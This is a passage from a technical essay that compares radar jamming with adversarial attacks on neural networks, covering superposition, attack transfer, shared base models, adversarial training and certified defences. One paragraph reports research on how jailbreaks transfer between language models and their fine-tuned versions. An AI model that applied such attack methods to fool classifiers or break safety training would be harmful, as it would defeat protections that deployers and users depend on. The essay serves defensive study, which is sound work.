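| 3 | 144° | 0.65 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 216° | 0 | −0.61 |
| 5 | 288° | 0 | −0.22 |

The network outputs class 2, for which there is no evidence. The arrow for class 3 points largely away from class 1 and partly towards class 2, so evidence for class 3 lowers the score of class 1 and raises that of class 2. The output becomes wrong once the evidence for class 3 exceeds about 0.62. Testing this network only on inputs with evidence for one class would never reveal the fault.

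Stevinson and colleagues give a formula for the best attack on a linear network of this kind. Let W_e be the table of weights that turns the input into the hidden point, w_j the readout arrow of the present answer and w_k that of the answer the attacker wants. An input change δ moves the hidden point by W_eδ and so changes the gap between the two scores by (w_k − w_j)·W_eδ. Among all changes of the same overall length, the one that moves the gap most satisfies

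δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

In the five-class network, the attacker who wants class 2 instead of class 1 should therefore change the evidence for classes 1 to 5 in the proportions −0.69, +0.69, +1.12, 0 and −1.12. The largest changes are to classes 3 and 5, which are neither the right class nor the one he wants. If evidence can't fall below zero, he has to leave class 5 unchanged, but he can still succeed with evidence of 0.78 for class 1, 0.22 for class 2 and 0.36 for class 3. The scores are then about 0.56 for class 1 and 0.57 for class 2, although class 1 has more than twice as much evidence as any other class.

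The arrangement of the arrows also determines whether the attack works on another network. Rotating the whole figure doesn't change the angles between the arrows, so a rotated copy makes the same mistakes. But suppose a second network places the classes around the circle in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Class 3 is now a neighbour of class 1 and supports it. The input that fooled the first network gives class 1 a score of 1.20 and class 2 a score of −1.33, so the second network answers correctly.

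### Testing superposition on small networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked superposition to adversarial examples by experiment. In very small networks, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The paper leaves open how much of the problem superposition causes in practice, and notes that there are compelling theories that don't involve it.

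Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take the idea further and offer four lines of evidence, one of them theoretical. They list six known facts about adversarial examples and argue that superposition can account for all of them. For instance, they argue that the alterations look like noise because an attacker nudges many features that share nothing except an overlap with his target. They also reinterpret the experiment with wrong labels, suggesting that a new network can learn from the alterations because they contain overlapping combinations of useful features. These explanations show that the idea is flexible enough to fit the known facts, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

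Their other evidence comes from interventions. They built small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. Rarer features encourage superposition, so they varied the rarity to produce 30 networks with different amounts of it. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then made networks more resistant by training them on attacked inputs, which reduced superposition. In the networks they compared, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the resistant one.

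Making features rarer also changes the inputs on which Gorton and Lewis measured vulnerability. They acknowledge this but think it should have made the effect look smaller. The dip and some of the retrained networks point to a more serious limit of the theory, since networks with the same amount of superposition could differ in how well they resisted attack. To predict how a network will fail, an engineer has to know which features overlap as well as how much superposition there is.

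Stevinson and colleagues tested predictions made from that information. Their synthetic networks received several pieces of evidence for each class and had to identify the class with the largest total. An advantage of this task over photographs is that the researchers could add up the evidence again after an attack and check that the correct answer hadn't changed. They ran projected gradient descent against the networks and compared the attacks it found with the formula's predictions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

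| Classes | Hidden dimensions | Match with the formula | Match with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The match is partly to be expected, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the gap between two scores, and projected gradient descent follows the gradient of a closely related loss. Stevinson and colleagues also tried attacks that don't use the actual gradient. On the largest network, an attack that estimates the gradient from trial inputs reached 0.79, and one that searches using only the network's scores reached 0.55. Even 0.55 is far from random, so the geometry seems to guide attackers who know nothing about it.

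Stevinson and colleagues put the theory to a harder test by removing the cause, and the results supported it. When they gave the network as many hidden dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. With only two hidden dimensions, going from four classes to eight cut accuracy under attack from 75.8 to 11.1 percent. When they forced a single class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks among the other classes did not change its inputs. In this small setting, the repair resembles monopulse because the engineer knows in advance which attacks it rules out and why.

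They then used the same networks to study whether attacks made on one network also work on another. They trained ten networks from different random starting points under each of three conditions. When the pieces of evidence occurred independently, the networks arranged their classes in different ways, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in pairs, the pairs took up fixed positions relative to each other, and 33 percent transferred. In the last condition, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together. The networks then learned nearly the same arrangement, apart from rotation, and 98 percent of attacks transferred. Shared data can thus give separate networks a shared weakness, as Ilyas and colleagues had supposed, and in this case researchers can measure the arrangement the networks share.

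### From small networks to image classifiers

Researchers know a toy network's features because they chose them, but in a network that has learned from photographs they first have to find them. Gorton and Lewis know of no direct way to measure superposition in such a network, so for their remaining line of evidence they measured it indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the first one's internal numbers from a few entries in a large dictionary. The autoencoder should do worse when more features share the space. They applied it to versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different strengths, and it rebuilt the numbers of the more resistant versions more accurately.

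This fits the theory but doesn't show that superposition is the cause. According to Ilyas and colleagues, training on attacked images stops a network from relying on fragile patterns. Without those patterns, the network may have fewer features to store, which would also make the autoencoder's task easier. Robustness could therefore reduce superposition, rather than the other way around. Testing this would require reducing superposition in a real classifier and seeing whether attacks became harder, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing so.

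They also counted how many dictionary features an image activated in the last stage of ResNet18. Ordinary images activated 126 on average, and images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351, as one would expect if the attack changes many features slightly at once. But the fast gradient sign method raised the average only to 128. A defender who used this count to detect attacks might therefore catch the stronger method but miss the simpler one.

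To study real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, and forced the information through a narrow layer just before the class scores. In that layer the features are the classes themselves, so the researchers could read each class's direction from the weights. When an attack changed the network's answer from truck to car, it also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as the overlaps between the class directions predicted. With ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The researchers left truck and car out of this calculation because the attack changes those two scores by definition.

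The effect doesn't depend on the classifier being inaccurate. The transformer with a two-dimensional layer got only about 59 percent of ordinary test images right, but ResNet-50, an older type of classifier, reached 94.5 percent with the same narrow layer, and the correlation was still 0.80.

It does depend on crowding, which can arise without a narrow layer. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small and can leave a network using fewer dimensions than it has. Stevinson and colleagues raised this penalty from 0.1 to 2.0 in a network whose internal representation had 384 dimensions. The number it effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They used the lower penalty in their other image experiments. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the side effects, so at that penalty an engineer could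 have predicted very little from the last layer.

The theory has been less useful for repairing the weakness. Widening the last layer of the vision transformers did little to protect them, although the toy networks suggested it would. Going from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy on ordinary images from 57.6 to 89.1 percent, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent. Stevinson and colleagues report these figures to show that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The figures also imply that removing the crowding at the last layer left nearly all of the weakness in place. The attacks may exploit overlaps in earlier layers, or something unrelated to superposition.

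The experiments show that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary. They say that attacks find whichever weakness requires the smallest change. Radars have multiple weaknesses too, but an engineer who protects a radar against range gate pull-off can usually name the next trick to worry about. With an image classifier, the engineer can't yet say whether the next attack will exploit the same cause in another layer or a different cause.

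The disagreement with Ilyas and colleagues matters for the same reason. If the fragility comes from the patterns in the data, any network that learns those patterns will be fragile too, and the defender has to give up some accuracy or collect different data. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. If so, a defender could keep the feature and rearrange the network. Their toy experiments show this is possible in principle, but given the results for wider layers, defenders shouldn't expect it to be easy in a deep network.

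Their account of transfer also becomes less certain for networks that have learned from more data. They adapted a vision transformer, already trained on about 14 million images, to the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It made almost no mistakes, and its class directions ended up evenly spaced, in a random order that differed from run to run. Under their theory, attacks that depend on that order should transfer poorly between such networks. If attacks still transfer well, the networks must share some other weakness.

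Larger networks have more dimensions, but they also learn more features. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conjecture that superposition will keep making networks vulnerable as they grow. They leave the question of whether it governs attacks on the largest networks to future work.

Stevinson and colleagues made a first attempt to look inside the image half of a CLIP network, a widely available model trained on pictures and captions. They applied sparse autoencoders, with a dictionary of 49,152 features, to 10,000 pairs of original and attacked images. Before comparing features, they checked whether the dictionary captured the attack by replacing the numbers in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The attacks had reduced the network's accuracy to zero, and with the reconstruction it recovered to only 1 or 2 percent in three of the layers they tried and 11 percent in the last.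 The reconstruction therefore preserved most of what fooled the network, and an engineer can examine it feature by feature. They present this as a test of the tool, and have yet to use it to trace an error in the CLIP network back to particular overlaps.

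## What an attacker must know, and which other systems the same attack fools

A defender who can't explain why his network failed still has to work out who could repeat the attack and which of his other systems it would fool. If the attack works only on a network whose weights the enemy has stolen, he can withdraw that network. But if it also works on networks the enemy has never seen, all his other systems may be vulnerable.

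### What ignorance costs a jammer

A jammer's crew who don't know a radar's exact frequency can make up for it with power. They have to spread their noise over the whole range the radar might use, as they would against a radar that changes frequency. If that range is one gigahertz wide and the receiver accepts a band of one megahertz, they need a thousand times the power they would need if they knew the frequency. But the same noise also reaches every other radar within the jammer's beam that operates in that range, including types the crew have never heard of.

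Chaff requires even less knowledge. A thin metal strip reflects radio waves best when it is about half a wavelength long, so strips of 1.5 centimetres suit any radar that works near 10 gigahertz. The crew don't need to know the radar's pulse pattern.

Deception takes less power but more knowledge, because the crew must fit the false signal to a particular radar's pulses and scanning method. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar requirement for radars that build up a picture of the ground as they fly past. A transmitter that stores and replays the radar's pulses could put false objects anywhere in the picture, but its operator would have to track the radar very accurately. The false picture could fool a human analyst as well as a program.

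An engineer can therefore calculate how much extra power makes up for a missing fact about a radar, but nobody can yet do this for a neural network. So researchers give an attacker less and less information and measure how much damage he still does.

### Taking information away from the attacker

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind for their 2022 report. They attacked a small network that sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes and got 73 percent right. Public models were already much more accurate, but a small network let them train many versions quickly. They used the fast gradient sign method, changing every pixel, and varied what the attacker knew. An attacker without the weights had to train a surrogate model.

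| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% | 65 |
| Training images and architecture | 10% | 63 |
| Training images only | 16% | 57 |
| Architecture only | 15% | 58 |
| None of these | 18% | 55 |

The attacker who knew least still did 85 percent of the damage that full knowledge made possible. But accuracy had little room to fall further, because guessing among ten classes gets 10 percent right. An attack strong enough to bring every result close to that level will show little difference between attackers who know more and those who know less. A weaker attack might have shown a larger benefit from knowledge.

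The supposedly ignorant attacker also knew the task and the ten classes, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 is uniform enough for him to train a surrogate very similar to the target. When they heavily blurred his training images to imitate a different sensor, the target got 20 percent right instead of 18. That difference is small, but blurred photographs of the same kinds of object are still much like the originals.

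The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the attacker's skill from that of distortion alone. Zhang and colleagues report neither the perturbation budget nor the effect of random changes of the same size. If random changes alone had lowered the accuracy to 50 percent, for example, the surrogate would account for only 32 points of the 55-point drop the ignorant attacker caused. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise did far less harm than much smaller calculated changes, so distortion probably explains only part of the drop, though how much depends on the unreported budget.

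Zhang and colleagues tried crude interference on sound, and it worked better than a calculated attack. A program that identified speakers of Mandarin from their voices was right 82 percent of the time on average. An alteration calculated to be inaudible lowered this to 70 percent, white noise to 56, and recording the voice at a lower sampling rate to 32. Even cutting the rate by a tenth, which a listener wouldn't notice, lowered accuracy significantly. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the calculated attack was built to fool programs that transcribe speech, and the white noise wasn't limited to the same strength. Still, an attacker who knows nothing about a network may do best with the equivalent of noise jamming.

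In the image experiment, full knowledge gained the attacker only ten points, so secrecy would save the defender roughly that much. Zhang and colleagues considered replacing a stolen model with a spare, much as a radar crew might switch to a frequency the enemy hasn't heard. To get three independent models, they divided the training images among them, which made each model weaker. Against the ignorant attacker, the spares got only 10 to 12 percent right, compared with 18 percent for one model trained on all the images. The researchers still advise the military to protect its weights and training data, but concede that knowing the details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in this experiment.

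### The perturbation budget and transfer

Later work has made the RAND result look less typical. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have exaggerated transfer by allowing attackers a budget of 16/255 and counting any wrong label as a success. Changes that large may damage the picture so much that many networks fail even if they share no weakness.

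They therefore reduced the budget to 4/255 and used only images that every network in the comparison had classified correctly before the attack. In a further test, the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, which simply damaging the image would rarely do. They computed attacks on ResNet-50 and tried them on three other ordinary classifiers. The table gives the average success rate for projected gradient descent, which was not designed to transfer, and for OPS, the strongest attack they tried that was.

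| Budget and aim | Projected gradient descent | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255, any wrong label | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| 4/255, any wrong label | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| 16/255, a chosen label | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| 4/255, a chosen label | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Both attacks succeeded against ResNet-50 itself at least 95 percent of the time in all four tests, so the low figures are due to poor transfer rather than a failure to find an attack.

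The table supports the advice to use smaller budgets better than it supports the explanation about distortion. At 16/255, projected gradient descent could change each pixel value as much as OPS could, yet it fooled the other classifiers only 6.2 percent of the time. The pattern of the changes therefore matters as well as their size. OPS may find patterns that exploit a weakness the classifiers share, or that hide more of the picture within the same limit. Scrambling the OPS patterns while keeping the changes the same size would help to tell these explanations apart.

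The choice of surrogate also made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues computed the OPS attack on a different ordinary classifier, ConvNeXt-B, at 16/255, its average success rose from 71.9 to 95.5 percent. An attacker who doesn't know the target can't tell in advance which surrogate will work better.

### Weaknesses that hardened models share

The most common way to harden a classifier is to train it on attacked images, which is called adversarial training. Attacks on a hardened network are harder to find, but those that succeed are more likely to fool other networks than attacks prepared on an unhardened one.

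Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, hardened 36 networks of different designs. For the main comparison, they computed attacks on ordinary and hardened versions of four small designs, then tried them on both versions of eight larger designs. They used 2,000 photographs and an attack budget of 16/255.

| Attack computed on | Accuracy of hardened targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
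|---|---|---|
| Hardened models | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary models | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Hardened surrogates produced the more damaging attacks, by about 35 points against hardened targets but only 6 against ordinary ones. Figures are safer to compare within a column than across a row, because hardening also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the 36 hardened networks got between 50 and 72 percent of those right.

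The attack budget also limits what this result shows, because Awad and colleagues trained their networks to resist changes of 2/255 and then attacked them with changes eight times as large. Even at 5/255, a direct attack by projected gradient descent left every hardened network with less than 13 percent accuracy.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison at 4/255 with four hardened classifiers. Attacks computed on one of them fooled another only 5.8 percent of the time on average. This is about twice the 2.8 percent for ordinary classifiers, but both figures are low. The difference looks larger when they divide the success of the transferred attack by the success of a direct attack on the same target:

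normalised transfer = success of the transferred attack / success of a direct attack

For example, an attack computed on the hardened Swin-B classifier fooled the hardened ViT-B on 13.6 percent of images, while a direct attack on ViT-B succeeded on 42.0 percent. The ratio of the two, 0.32, estimates how much of ViT-B's remaining weakness an attacker can find by studying Swin-B. Across the twelve pairs, the ratio ranges from about 0.10 to 0.32. For ordinary classifiers it would be about 0.03, if direct attacks succeed on nearly every image, as they did on ResNet-50. A commander who wants to know how often his sensor will fail needs the transferred attack's success rate, which is still small.

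Both teams looked for the cause in the parts of the picture that the networks use. Wang and colleagues computed the gradient for every pixel value, recorded +1 or −1 where it exceeded a threshold and 0 elsewhere, and compared the resulting maps. The maps of ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common, but those of hardened classifiers overlapped, even between architectures, and concentrated on the object. Awad and colleagues found that, in a photograph of an ostrich, a hardened network relied on the head, body and legs, while its ordinary counterpart relied on feather texture and patches of background.

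If this explanation is right, hardening makes a network's failures somewhat more like a radar's. Disturbing an ostrich's head and legs will impair any network that recognises the bird by them, just as strips of the right length will impair any radar operating near 10 gigahertz. Both the defender and the attacker can then predict transfer better. However, Awad and colleagues base the explanation on maps for a few networks, and haven't shown that changing which parts of an image a network relies on changes how well attacks transfer.

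Wang and colleagues got a much higher figure for another kind of defence, which cleans the image before the classifier sees it. Some cleaners blur or compress the image. Others add random noise and then remove it with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures, in the hope that the attacker's changes will disappear with the noise. The team computed an attack through one fast diffusion cleaner, averaging over several runs because the cleaner behaves randomly, and tried it on eight other cleaners. At 4/255 it succeeded 80.4 percent of the time on average, with rates of 96.2 percent against a simple blur and 58.0 percent against the most resistant cleaner.

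The average includes a classifier with no cleaner, but leaving that out lowers it only to 79.5 percent. Damage from the cleaners themselves explains little of it, since they caused errors on about 7 percent of the images when there was no attack. A more important limitation is that every cleaner was paired with the same ResNet-50, whose weights the attacker had. The figure therefore shows that a defender can't protect a known classifier by keeping his choice of cleaner secret, but not how well the attack would work against an unknown classifier.

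Even an attacker who had the classifier needed to choose a suitable cleaner to practise on. When Wang and colleagues computed the attack through a simple averaging filter, it succeeded every time against another blurring filter but only 7.4 percent of the time against DiffPure, a diffusion cleaner. The attack computed through the fast diffusion cleaner succeeded against DiffPure 63.6 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that an attack tuned to a weak cleaner relies on changes that a stronger one removes.

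### Many systems on one base model

Developers often take a base model, a network already trained on a large general collection of data (pretraining), and train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). An armed force could save a great deal of data and computing time by building its drone classifiers, satellite-image readers and document tools from one base model, but it might also copy one set of weaknesses into all of them.

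Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much a common origin matters to whether an attack on one detector fools another. They trained 60 detectors to tell real photographs of faces from artificial ones, combining six backbones (designs for the main part of the network), two kinds of pretraining, and five sets of training images. They altered 2,000 fake images to fool each detector, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and tested the results on all the others, giving 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target. They then compared pairs that shared one characteristic with pairs that didn't, holding the others fixed.

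They used AutoAttack, which combines several standard methods, and CW-EOT, which looks for changes to an image that still work after it is slightly rotated, shifted or resized. The table shows how many percentage points each shared characteristic added to the success rate.

| What surrogate and target shared | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| The same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| The same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
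| The same training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the broad family of design | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Two systems built on the same base model usually share both its backbone and its pretraining. These were the two characteristics that mattered most under AutoAttack, and two of the three that mattered most under CW-EOT. Shared pretraining increased transfer even between different backbones, which can't have started from the same weights. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that networks pick up fragile patterns from their data. Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once, so their results don't show how much the figures would vary between training runs.

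A shared base model matters even more for attacks on a network's internal numbers. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why with two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently inside. The first turns an input x into H internal numbers, φ(x), and multiplies them by a list of weights w. The second rotates the internal numbers and adjusts its weights to compensate. An attacker who changes the input does exactly the same harm to both networks, since they agree on every input. But if he adds a change δ to the internal numbers, the outputs change by

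w·δ in the first network, and w·(Qδ) in the second

where Q is the rotation. Suppose he chooses the δ that does most harm to the first network. If the rotation is random, the effect on the second is as likely to help as to hurt, and its average size, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about

√(2 / (πH))

With 512 internal numbers that is 3.5 percent.

Experiments mostly supported this. Gupta and colleagues trained ten copies of one image classifier from different random starting points. Changes to the images worked about as well on copies the attacker hadn't used as on those it had, whereas changes to the internal numbers mostly failed on the unused copies. But the image changes were very large. The smallest limit on them was 0.25, about 64/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1, so Wang and colleagues' criticism applies here too.

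Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in language models, where the attacker wanted a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give harmful answers its developers meant it to refuse. When the attacker inserted numbers directly into one model's internal representation of the text, the same numbers almost always failed on models that other developers had trained independently. But they often worked just as well on fine-tuned versions of the same model. The researchers fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 versions including the original. The internal representations of any two versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. Fine-tuning lasted at most 800 steps, and longer training might have separated the versions further.

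An enemy who paints a vehicle or speaks into a radio changes only the model's input, so it usually doesn't help the defender that attacks on a model's internal numbers fail to transfer to other models. A language model that uses a separate network to translate pictures into its internal numbers may be an exception. Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture given to such a model acts like an internal attack, which would explain why two earlier teams couldn't transfer picture-based jailbreaks between these models. Text jailbreaks did transfer, with success rates from zero to 100 percent, and seemed to work better on models that shared a language model with the ones originally attacked. A force that builds all its tools on one language model would lose some of the protection that differences between models provide.

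Hardening a model can protect it from an attacker who has only the public original, but much less from one who has another hardened version. Wang and colleagues tested a program that answers questions about pictures, changing only the network that processes the image. One version used the ordinary CLIP network, and three used versions of CLIP that other researchers had hardened. With pixel changes limited to 4/255 of the full range, attacks computed on ordinary CLIP fooled the hardened versions at most 0.6 percent of the time. An attack computed on one hardened version, FARE, fooled another, SimCLIP, 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.8 percent for an attack computed on SimCLIP itself.

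For a military force, the greatest danger of a common base model may be that many systems fail together. Suppose an attack has a 20 percent chance of fooling each of ten classifiers. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million. If they share the weakness completely, the chance is one in five. On average two classifiers fail in both cases, so the difference would not show up in a test that measures only the average. Real systems would fall between these extremes, and the 20 percent would probably be higher if the enemy could also study the base model.

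### Attacking without feedback

Mamede and colleagues' results also show how much an attacker gains from being able to test attacks on the target. With a surrogate chosen blindly, AutoAttack fooled the target 7.2 percent of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.5 percent. The researchers then calculated how often an attacker could succeed by trying many surrogates on each image and keeping any version that worked. Even when they excluded surrogates that shared the target's backbone or were trained on all of its training images, at least one version fooled the target for 64.5 percent of the images.

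The 64.5 percent is an upper limit, which an attacker could reach only if he could learn from the target which version had worked. He would need to run two attacks on each of 30 or 40 surrogates, producing 60 or 80 versions of every image. He could also use surrogates with the same pretraining as the target, so the figure doesn't describe a target with a secret base model. The figure suggests that many versions succeed or fail on the same images, so extra surrogates add less than they would if the versions succeeded independently. If 60 independent versions each had even a 5 percent chance of success, at least one would work for about 95 percent of the images.

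An attacker who can submit images to a public deepfake detector gets this feedback easily. An enemy who wants to hide a vehicle from a drone may get only one attempt, and the drone's camera gives no sign of whether it worked. A jamming crew is often better informed, because a tracking radar has to transmit, and the crew can listen for it to stop tracking and start searching again. The enemy hiding the vehicle has to plan on the average result for a surrogate model chosen blindly, because he can't tell whether his own is better or worse. For an important operation, he may prefer a smokescreen or a tarpaulin, whose effect he can judge by looking.

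Defenders can test transfer in advance because they have the target, but they can't try every surrogate an enemy might build. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose testing a sample of surrogates, some similar to the target and some very different. They would measure similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares whether two networks given the same images treat the same pairs as alike. A score of 1 means full agreement. For image classifiers, they suggest at least one surrogate above about 0.55 and one below about 0.35. They would use the results to estimate the overall risk, but they haven't tested the proposal experimentally.

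Rotating one network's internal numbers doesn't change this measure, so it is a poor guide to whether attacks on those numbers transfer. Gupta and colleagues found pairs of independent language models that scored as high as 0.99, although such attacks hardly ever transferred between them. A rotation doesn't affect attacks on inputs, so for those attacks the same property is an advantage.

The defender can calculate the score because he can run both networks, but an enemy without the target network can't. A shared base model weakens this advantage. An enemy who captures one drone can examine its classifier and test thousands of altered inputs on it before using any against the other drones. If their classifiers are closely related to the captured one, his tests will be a good guide to what will fool them.

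## Repairing a neural network and testing whether the repair holds

A defender can usually train a neural network to withstand the attack that has just fooled it. But if he doesn't know what caused the failure, he can't calculate how well the repair will hold against other attacks. A radar engineer can make that calculation for frequency hopping. The network's defender has to test the repair by attacking the network again, and the result depends partly on how good an attacker he is.

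### Retraining on the last attack

The simplest repair is to label examples of the attack correctly, add them to the training data and train the network further. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a program that finds vehicles in pictures from a synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along its flight path. The attack used a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a radar pulse back the way it came. A reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, enough to obscure objects near it.

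The program had to draw a box around each vehicle and classify it as one of ten types. Zhang and colleagues simulated the reflectors' echoes, added them to stored pictures, and scored the program by mean average precision. The score rises as a program finds more of the vehicles and makes fewer false reports, up to 100 percent for a perfect program.

| Test pictures | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
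| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

Retraining recovered 24 of the 25 points lost to the reflectors. Presumably the pictures still contained enough of each vehicle's own echo around the bright spot, and the network learned to rely on that echo.

However, this repair was for a reflector of one size in the centre of a vehicle. The enemy could use several reflectors, move them to the edges or make them larger. At a given wavelength, a corner reflector's cross-section grows with the fourth power of its width, so doubling the width would raise a cross-section of 500 square metres to about 8,000. Zhang and colleagues didn't test larger reflectors, but expect that a large enough one could hide everything around it. Retraining couldn't repair that failure, because the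 picture would no longer contain the information the network needs.

A narrow repair may still be good enough if the enemy's alternatives are clumsy. Zhang and colleagues consider reflectors a poor way to hide a vehicle, because bright spots attract attention and simple image processing can find them without a neural network.

Repairs are less reliable against an enemy who can search for another weakness. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a neural network that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. An attacking program that had learned by trial and error succeeded 91.2 percent of the time, and the researchers could see which of the network's inputs was its main weak point. Knowing this helped them repair it. Retraining reduced the attacker's success rate to 16.2 percent and its successes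 at that input from 36,610 to 1,339, while the network's ordinary accuracy fell only from about 96 to 94.5 percent. But it didn't help them predict where the network would fail next. A newly trained attacker found a different weak input, which then accounted for most of the successful attacks.

### Adversarial training and its cost

A defender can also produce attacks himself during training, without waiting for the enemy. In adversarial training, the computer looks for the weights θ that give the smallest average loss when every image has undergone the worst change the budget allows:

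minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

The computer alternates between the two halves of this problem. It runs projected gradient descent against the current weights to find a harmful δ for each image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. If the attack takes ten steps, each weight update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The attack only approximates the true maximum, so the network learns to resist the changes this method finds, and worse ones may exist.

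A linear classifier shows why this training can reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose it distinguishes two classes using 1,000 pixel values, each measured relative to medium brightness. Each value averages +0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single value barely distinguishes the classes, but the sum of all 1,000 averages +20 in one class and −20 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the classifier is right about 98 percent of the time.

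An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can shift every value by more than the 0.02 that separates it from medium brightness. The sum for the first class then averages about −11 instead of +20, and accuracy falls to about 12 percent. Adversarial training would make the classifier ignore all 1,000 values, because under the worst attack each one on average favors the wrong class. The classifier would lose the accuracy they provided and have to rely on any larger differences in the images. These values are a simple case of the fragile but useful features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

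*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the drawback of hardening for 186 image classifiers from RobustBench, a public catalogue of defended models. The table gives averages for three of its four tests. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

| Images and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss compared with an ordinary model of the same design |
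|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The ImageNet comparison is the cleanest because Bunzel had accuracy figures for ordinary models of exactly the same design in every case, whereas many of the CIFAR models had to be compared with a closely related design. When only exact matches are counted, the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points.

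The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the catalogue classifies 75.28 percent of images correctly under attack and 93.6 percent without one. Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026, but its CIFAR-10 models date from 2024 or earlier, so a newer model may have beaten its score under attack. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5 percent without an attack, so the robust model makes almost 13 times as many mistakes on ordinary images.

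Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose the ordinary classifier fails on every attacked image, and a fraction q of all images are attacked ones. The two classifiers are equally accurate overall when

99.5(1 − q) = 93.6(1 − q) + 75.28q

which gives q ≈ 0.07. Hardening improves overall accuracy if the enemy alters more than about 7 percent of the images. The threshold is higher if he lacks the weights and some of his attacks fail on the ordinary classifier. A commander may still accept a worse average to protect the few images that matter most, since the enemy will choose which ones to alter.

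Adversarial training also covers only the kind of change that its formula allows. A limit of 8/255 per pixel value excludes a brightly coloured sticker, which changes a few values by far more. The defender can include stickers in the training, but must then choose their size, number and position, much as Zhang and colleagues chose one size of reflector.

### Certified defence

A certified defence provides a mathematical proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the network's answer. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and outputs the most common label. The noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

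Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, A, and pB the probability of the runner-up, B. The vote cannot change if the attacker's alteration is shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

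An alteration of length r shifts all the noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations of the noise. However the classifier assigns labels to images, the probability of A cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the probability of B cannot rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). A wins the vote as long as the first limit is above the second, and setting the two equal gives the formula for R.

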